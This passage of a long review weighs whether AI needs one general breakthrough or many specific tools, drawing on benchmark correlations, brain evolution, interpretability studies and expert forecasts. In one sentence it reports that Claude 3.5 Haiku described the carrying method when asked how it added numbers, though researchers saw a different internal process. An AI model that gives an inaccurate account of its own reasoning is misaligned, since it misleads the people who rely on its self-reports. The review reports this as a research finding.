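Krakauer explains this by saying that every company followed the same recipe in 2023, and that they later diverged by adding reasoning, tools and special training for programming. That is plausible, but the samples are tiny. If the correlation measured on seven or eight models is 0.9, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The lowest figure, 64%, comes from only four models, and no second component was statistically significant in any period with enough models to test.

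Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations among five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction almost guarantees an average of about −0.25 even if there are no such trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the general component is much like subtracting each model's own average, which leaves five remainders that must add up to roughly zero. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. These were competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

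Larger studies from the same year found a strong single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, and one factor accounted for 81.5%. An AI judge graded some of the AGC-Bench tasks, and a judge with consistent tastes could create a false common factor, but the factor also appeared in the tasks scored by a formula.

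These studies mix strong and weak models, so they could miss a recent split among the best ones. Such a split is most likely in mathematics. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that most exam subjects closely followed a general trait, while school and college mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly. Within mathematics, abstract algebra and college mathematics differed from the general trait in opposite ways.

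Epoch AI has also built separate indexes for mathematics and software, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each uses the benchmark difficulties from the general index but recalculates a model's capability using only benchmarks in that subject. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is therefore better at mathematics than its general score would suggest. The method adjusts every subject to the same overall pace of improvement, so it can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software.

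A general index can help show whether a company's models are unusually uneven. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored above their general index in software and below it in mathematics. The software advantage has lasted, but the weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general scores there. Anthropic may have trained its models harder in mathematics, or improvements elsewhere may have carried over, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

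## Evidence from brains and from the insides of neural networks

Test scores can't show whether a person or a model has one general mechanism or many separate ones, but researchers can sometimes examine the brain or network directly. Hanson told AI Impacts that a major difference in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates would count against his view. Biologists have looked for such a difference by counting cells, scanning brains and comparing genes. AI researchers can go further by switching off any part of a trained network and seeing what it can no longer do.

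### A scaled-up primate brain

Elephants and some whales have larger brains than people, so many neuroscientists supposed that the human brain must be special in some other way. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, checked this against cell counts. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a liquid and counts the cells in samples of it. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons (nerve cells) is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves get bigger. In primates it is only about 11 times as heavy. These rules predict how many neurons a brain of human weight should have:

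| Neurons | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg | Primate brain of 1.5 kg | Human brain, as counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is within 8% of the primate prediction. The prediction is much less accurate for the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles most perception, planning and language. Even after adjusting for the human cortex being lighter than predicted, the rule predicts about 22 billion cortical neurons, while the actual number is about 16 billion. The prediction for the total is still close largely because most neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which is best known for coordinating movement.

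The counts are also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex. But all three averages are below 25 billion, so none is evidence that the human cortex is unusually dense for the brain's size.

People have a large number of cortical neurons in absolute terms, about twice as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The location of neurons also matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum.

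Cell counts are a poor guide to wiring, just as two computer chips with equal numbers of transistors can have quite different designs. Brain scans do show at least one clear difference in wiring between humans and other primates. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues found that a bundle of fibres linking language areas at the front and side of the human brain reaches far into the temporal lobe in people, but much less far, if at all, in chimpanzees and macaques. The human bundle is an extension of a connection other primates have, rather than a new kind of structure. Some other features have turned out to be less distinctive than researchers thought. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005) described large spindle-shaped neurons as unique to apes and humans, but researchers have since found them in whales and elephants.

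Genetic evidence also suggests that fairly small changes made the human brain large. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the brain's size mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into infancy, and attributes that growth to changes in how a few regulators control other genes. ARHGAP11B, a gene that people have and chimpanzees lack, began as a partial copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues put it into mouse embryos, where it increased the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. They later traced this effect to a single-letter change in the gene's DNA. Another human gene, SRGAP2C, makes connections between neurons mature more slowly and lets more of them form.

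### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

A brain that was simply better at everything should beat an ape's brain at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and some involved other people, such as following a person's gaze. The table gives the share of correct responses for each group and for three of the tasks:

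| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special social skills for learning from their group, and that these skills later make everything else possible. This fits Hanson's view well, because it makes the original human advantage narrow.

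The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. The tie on physical tasks depends partly on the stick task, which each participant had one chance to try. Without it, the children would have scored 73% and the chimpanzees 67%. About two-thirds of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. On the other social tasks, the children led by about 20 points. The demonstrators were also human, though Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made no significant difference. They also acknowledge that people may have a much more general advantage in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including what others think.

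### The cultural threshold

Slightly better copying could have taken people past Hanson's threshold for accumulating culture, so that they began to keep inventions instead of losing nearly all of them. Suppose four learners watch each person who knows a skill. If each learner has a 20% chance of picking it up, each expert leaves 0.8 successors on average, and after ten generations only 11% as many people know the skill. If the chance is 30%, each expert leaves 1.2 successors, and after ten generations six times as many people know it.

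More detailed simulations also produce thresholds. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, larger brains and richer culture could promote each other's growth only in a species that already learned well enough and lived where useful inventions were possible.

Accumulation may not be what sets people apart, though. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that other animals' cultures also accumulate changes and pass them on faithfully. They think human culture is unusual because it can keep growing in new directions. If so, Hanson's account needs to explain why other species' cultures stop where they do, and better copying alone may not explain that.

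### A bigger capacity for information

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human intelligence is unique because people can store more information of every kind and pass it faster between different parts of the mind, not because they have a special social skill. In one of their examples, food is always under whichever of three wooden objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials on average to get 90% right. Children aged three to five needed about 203, and six-year-olds about 96. The rule is not social, although language and instruction may have helped the children.

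More memory can give a learner a new kind of ability. A learner who can hold only three items at once will see ABA and BAB in the sequence ABABAB, but never a full repetition of AB. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a computer model that looked for short programs to describe sequences. For sequences of fewer than about four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so the model could only memorise them. With slightly more memory, it began to find rules.

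This also offers a reply to Herrmann's results. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do whatever children can until the children are about three. If so, a test at two and a half would be too early to show much of the general advantage. They explain the gap on social tasks by arguing that learning from a demonstration is demanding, because the learner can't control its timing or pace.

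Cantlon and Piantadosi say that social situations and objects may place different demands on information processing, and that nobody can yet measure capacity directly for most complex behaviour. Without such measurements, it will be hard to distinguish a general capacity that helps most with social tasks from a special social skill.

### Why a small change can support either view

A few genetic changes over several million years seem too few to have produced thousands of new mental modules. A supporter of a general theory can therefore argue that primate brains already used a powerful general method, and that evolution only had to give people more of it. Salamon and colleagues said this pattern would favour general principles. Hanson can argue from the same facts that culture supplied the new tools one at a time, once people could copy well enough, so evolution didn't need to produce them.

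In the comparison of brains that Hanson proposed, a new structure in the human brain would therefore have counted heavily against him. Its absence doesn't favor either side, because both would expect no new structure if people have a larger version of an older design.

Nobody can ethically raise children without human culture to see what their brains can do without it, but researchers have done the reverse by raising apes among people. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a child and a bonobo received similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than it produced. Access to culture was not enough for the bonobo to match the child's language production, but the experiment can't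 show whether it lacked general capacity or something specific to language.

### Does the cortex run one learning algorithm?

The strongest argument from neuroscience for a breakthrough algorithm is that evolution may already have found one. The cortex is a thin sheet, and much of it has six layers with similar types of cell. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay he proposed that every area of the cortex consists of similar columns that carry out the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex processes sight and the auditory cortex processes sound because they receive different signals.

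Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this by operating on newborn ferrets. They cut off the normal input to a relay station for hearing, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes and developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, arranged in a map somewhat like the one in a normal visual cortex.

A later experiment showed that the ferrets could use these signals to see. Sur's group rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and used the normal side to train the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When the group then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light, even though the signal had reached the auditory cortex.

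This is impressive evidence that one piece of cortex can learn to do what another normally does. But the ferrets' new maps were less orderly than normal ones and their sight was less sharp, so the auditory cortex was not fully interchangeable with the visual cortex. Seeing and hearing also both involve finding patterns in sensory signals, and the experiment didn't test whether the same tissue could learn to plan or speak.

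The cortex isn't perfectly uniform either. In primates, the main visual area has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas, and one of the six layers is thin or hard to find in the motor cortex. Adult brains also have highly specialised areas. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical puzzles. But John Duncan and others have found a network of areas at the front and top of the brain that becomes active in almost any difficult task.

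Specialised areas don't rule out a common learning method, because learning can create them. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. Reading is a clearer case, because writing is too recent for evolution to have built an area for it. Yet people who learn to read develop a patch that responds to written words, in much the same place in nearly everyone. The consistent location suggests that inherited connections guide what each area learns. The cortex may well have one flexible learning method, but nobody has identified that method, and the cortex starts with a good deal of built-in structure.

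### Most of the volume, little of the design

Even a complete theory of the cortex might leave out much of what makes a brain work. Hanson compares the brain to a program, which implies that a few simple routines could fill most of the brain's volume while the rest contains most of its design.

The cerebellum shows how a theory could explain most of the brain's neurons but leave most of the mind unexplained. It holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in a very regular circuit, and in 1969 Marr proposed a short theory of how that circuit learns. If the theory is right, it accounts for the arrangement of most human neurons. Yet doctors in China reported in 2014 that a 24-year-old woman had been living without a cerebellum. She could walk, talk and raise a child, though her gait was unsteady and her speech was slurred.

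Much of the variety in the brain's cells is in small, evolutionarily old regions. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains by which genes were active. They found 461 broad groups and 3,313 finer ones. The midbrain and hindbrain, which help control functions such as breathing, sleep and movement, were especially diverse. This looks like Hanson's 100,000 extra lines, although different types of cells don't necessarily provide different mental tools.

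The size of the genome roughly limits how much information the brain's inherited design can contain. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's connections, which by some estimates number in the hundreds of trillions, so most of the detail must come from general rules of growth and from learning. But 100,000 lines of code with 40 characters each take up only 4 megabytes, about half a percent of the genome's capacity, so DNA has ample room for Hanson's program as well as for a general learning method.

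### A network that adds by turning a dial

Artificial networks are much easier to examine than brains, and in a few cases researchers have found a clean general algorithm inside one. The best-known example involves modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours, showing it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

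The network soon learned the sums it was trained on but got nearly all the others wrong, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After thousands more rounds of training, it became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues found that it does this by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

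$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

Here that gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching rule for sines gives 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of its angular distance from 60°. Two o'clock scores 1, but one and three o'clock score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network gets round this by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second dial turns 150° for each hour:

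| Hours away from the right answer | 30° dial | 150° dial | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores a full point above the next-best answer, instead of 0.13. The researchers found about five such dials in their network. Nobody had programmed this method. Training penalised large values inside the network, which gradually favoured the compact method over the memorised table.

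The result is close to what Yudkowsky asks for in his parable about addition, since a machine moved from a list of sums to a rule. It also bears on lumpiness. The network's score on new sums jumped abruptly, but the researchers could see the dials forming gradually long before the jump. However, the task was tiny and had an exact mathematical structure. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues also found in 2023 that small changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same task, or several methods at once.

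### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts that several such models use to solve short sums. They found a small set of important neurons (units that each compute one number). Most of these neurons followed a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, such as responding when one of the numbers in the sum was in a certain range or when the answer ended in a certain digit.

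In the problem 226 − 68, for example, some neurons might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, and others that of answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A few more heuristics can then make 158 the most likely answer. No neuron does the subtraction, and the heuristics don't have to act in any particular order. Nikankin and colleagues found that this "bag of heuristics" explained most of the models' accuracy, and that in a model they followed during training, it was already the main source of accuracy early on.

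This is a small example of the many-tools view, in a subject that has a short general rule. But in 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described some of the same models differently. They reported that language models represent numbers on a spiral and add them partly by rotation, much like Nanda's network. The two accounts may be compatible. A rotation that repeats every ten numbers will make some neurons respond to a particular last digit, so a collection of heuristics in individual neurons could be part of a more regular method used by the whole network.

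Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer and another worked out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw inside it. Newer models can also use the schoolbook method by writing down each step. The general rule is then in the written steps, and the network needs its heuristics only to add single digits.

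### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict accurately without learning the principle behind its data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it became extremely good at predicting where a planet would go next. Every path followed Newton's law of gravity:

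$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the forces on planets. A model that had learned the law should have needed very few examples, but this one did badly. They then used a program to search for formulas that described the model's predictions. The program found complicated formulas that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

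The model was not originally trained to predict forces, and it may not have needed them. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse, and five points are enough to determine an ellipse exactly. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can therefore continue the curve without representing the force that produces it. Johannes Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them. But Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, which a curve fitted to orbits does not.

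Vafa's result suggests that accurate prediction alone can't establish the general-theory view. A network with a low loss has learned regularities in its data, but they may be local shortcuts rather than the deepest law available. That result doesn't show that networks can't learn such laws, since Nanda's network did learn the structure of its task. Vafa's model might have done better if it had been trained on problems that shortcuts can't solve.

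### Shared and specialised parts of large models

Large models seem to contain both kinds of machinery. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much of the same internal machinery to represent smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, then used separate parts to produce a word in the right language. The proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If this pattern is general, larger models make more use of shared machinery as well as adding more separate parts. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

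Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during real sentences with activity during lists of meaningless words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same test to 18 language models and found units that responded much more to sentences. Switching off about 1% of a model's units severely damaged its language when they came from this group, but did much less damage when they were chosen at random. The researchers also looked for units specialised for difficult reasoning or for thinking about other people. Only some models had them, so similar training does not always produce the same specialised units.

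In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried to separate what a model has memorised from the mechanisms it uses for many inputs. They measured how much the model's loss, averaged over many texts, rose when they slightly changed its adjustable values in different directions. A direction that many texts depend on affects this average much more than one that matters for only a single memorised passage. Removing the directions with little effect destroyed most of the model's ability to recite passages from its training data. It also considerably harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, but barely harmed logical reasoning.

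That result is hard to fit into a pure version of either view. The parts used for logic seem to be widely shared, as the general-theory view predicts. Arithmetic, which has a short general rule, depended more on specialised parts, as one would expect from a bag of heuristics.

### A simple rule can learn complicated things

Much of the disagreement about brains and networks comes from confusing a learning rule with what a network learns from it. Nanda's network and language models are trained with much the same rule, but Nanda's network learned a few dials, while language models learn a vast collection of facts, heuristics and shared mechanisms. We therefore can't infer how complicated the learned contents are from how complicated the rule is, or vice versa.

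The same rule can create specialised parts that the designer did not build in. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects. It developed largely separate systems for the two, much as the human brain does. Anyone who looked only at the finished network might conclude that faces and objects require different learning methods, even though the network learned both with the same one.

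In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disputed that learning itself was simple, arguing that a project could become much better at learning only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Modern networks are evidence against that claim, because developers use nearly the same training rule for text, pictures, proteins and weather, and an improvement to it often helps in several of these fields. The evidence better supports his view of what the rule produces, which in large models is often the untidy collection he expected.

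The distinction also affects how useful a successful theory would be. A developer who finds a better learning rule can use it without understanding anything the model learns. Someone who wants to know whether a particular model will give safe medical advice needs to understand its contents, and a short theory of the learning rule may not help much. To explain how one model does arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues had to examine individual neurons and sort them by the patterns they responded to, and most of what a large model can do is much harder to describe than subtraction.

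## Expert forecasts, and when an unlikely breakthrough is worth seeking

Nobody understands brains or neural networks well enough to calculate how far AI still has to go, so people usually ask experts. In the 1960s experts expected machines to match people soon, but by 2012 some of the most experienced thought it would take centuries. Even if a breakthrough is unlikely, it could still be worth looking for.

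### Hanson's estimate of a century or more

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) described returning to a conference on reasoning with probabilities, the part of AI he had once worked in. He guessed that in 20 years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go.

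Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers in other fields. He asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. These are some of the answers:

| Researcher and year | Field | Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
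| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster for five years |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

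Four people told Hanson that progress was speeding up, all of them between 2014 and 2016. Acceleration can change this kind of estimate a lot. If a field that has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years starts to double its speed every five years, it will cover the remaining 90% in about 23 years instead of 180.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied Hanson's method to his own sample and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Counting from 2020, Hanson's sample implied a median wait of 372 years, and the larger survey implied 36. Experience explained part of the gap. In the larger survey, answers from the eight people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield implied a wait of 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. The newcomers may have been naive, or they may have seen only the recent,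 faster progress.

In 2019, Hanson still told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. He thought the excitement resembled earlier booms, when demonstrations had also impressed people. He distrusted surveys in which researchers said 40 or 50 years, because asking when most workers would lose their jobs produced estimates about twice as long. He also thought an early surprise was unlikely because he expected human-level AI to need a great many small advances. If most of those are still missing, the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero, whereas a single breakthrough with an average wait of 200 years would have a 0.5% chance each year.

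At Hanson's 2012 rate, AI should have covered another 3.5% to 7% of the distance to human level by 2026. The most impressive system he saw in 2012 described short videos in sentences, and human judges rated 27% of its sentences true. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. In computer-assisted training, where Hall had seen almost no progress, an AI tutor has beaten a well-taught Harvard class. Hanson's forecast of a century could still be right, since AI has not reached human level at everything, but the slow, steady rate he based it on has not held.

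*IABIED* (2025), a blogger's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers an explanation for the failed forecast. Hanson asked people who worked on elegant probability models, just as neural-network researchers, who mostly went to a different conference, were noticing a marked acceleration. The reviewer thinks Hanson was probably right that the research he surveyed would have needed a century or more. If so, the forecast failed because a rival method overtook the one he was measuring. Researchers who report how far their own approach has come can't warn of that, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to show that breakthroughs are rare.

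### What newer surveys say

Surveys now usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In the most quoted result, from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, of whom 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on (slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI), so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose AGI rather than of all 475.

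The question was also broader and less precise than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models, although it covered every current approach. The wording also leaves unclear whether a modest change of method, such as more reinforcement learning, still counts as scaling up. Someone who expected AGI from today's methods plus a few improvements could have answered either way.

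In the same survey, about 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would come from symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic. This answer is easier to check against events, because a few months later general language models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad by working in ordinary English.

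The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same scientists, economists, industry specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this would happen, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying each by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

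The panel has tended to be too cautious about the near future:

- In 2025, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is about 6% a year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and AI helped to prove it within about a year.
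- The median expert expected models to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by 2030. Soon after that survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
- In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

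Many of the forecasters who gave a low chance on the mathematics question thought AI would first need entirely new architectures. Most who gave a high chance expected better language models, proof-checking software and human collaborators to be enough.

People who expect rapid progress did better over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the forecasters expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and the group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. But accuracy about next year's benchmark scores is only weak evidence about when AI will be able to do every job.

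### Who thinks AI needs a new idea

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two disputes, one over whether scaling will keep improving AI and one over whether those improvements lead to general intelligence at all. Most prominent doubters now accept the improvements but dispute whether they lead to general intelligence.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet. Before leaving Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." (large language models). Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" many people take as an argument for language models, told Dwarkesh Patel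 in 2025 that such models learn to imitate people rather than to pursue goals in the world. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions.

Hassabis is in between. In interviews around the end of 2025, he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, but insisted that his company should push scaling as far as it would go. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects such remarks, quotes him as saying that about half of the effort goes into scaling. It also quotes John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, who said that "it's hard to know what we need."

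Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects present methods to lead to AGI. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he is "basically 70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. All four forecasters have a commercial interest in their views, since Brockman and Pachocki's company sells these models and LeCun and Sutskever run companies that depend on investors doubting them.

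The claim that a breakthrough exists is easily confused with the claim that AGI needs one. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quotes Altman betting that there is another architecture to find, "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs. Marcus reads this as a retreat. But Altman said only that such an architecture probably exists and that he would look for it with AI's help, which is consistent with thinking that present methods will reach AGI anyway.

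Recent events favour the optimists about present methods. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought useful AI agents would have to wait for a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. The researcher Andrej Karpathy expected the wait to last a decade. Two months later, he and tens of thousands of other programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no progress on the supposedly missing abilities in those two months, and explains the change by saying that "scaling and reinforcement learning worked" again. He adds that models still struggled to run a business.

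### How soon a new paradigm might come

In 2026 Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should not assume it is far off. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is:

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

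The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. Setting t to 9 gives a chance of one half, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. Setting t to 3 gives a 9/12, or 75%, chance of no such advance, leaving a 25% chance that one arrives within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of arrival within about five.

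The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next advance comparable to the transformer. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, then four entries in 14 years. Even the next great advance might not supply what is missing for AGI, or AGI might need several such advances. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that nobody can predict how much energy, computing power or data an unknown paradigm will need, so forecasts beyond such a shift are nearly uninformative.

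Steven Byrnes is more confident that there is something to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain proves there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, though all of them were far easier than building a mind.

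Alexander also argues that the big laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they "already have lying around". His forecast depends on somebody developing those proposals while scaling still works.

### Laboratories betting on another method

Several companies founded in 2025 and early 2026 are doing so. According to Transformer, their founders share the conviction that evolution gave human minds "some fundamental primitive of intelligence" that today's language models lack. That is close to the general-theory view, but they disagree about what the missing principle is:

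| Company | Founders | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | LeCun and others | Learn from video and other sensors to predict how the world will change |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learn by trial and error, without imitating people |
| Ndea | François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Use neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain examples |
| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy | Keep adapting cheaply after release |
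| Flapping Airplanes | Ben and Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | Learn from far less data |

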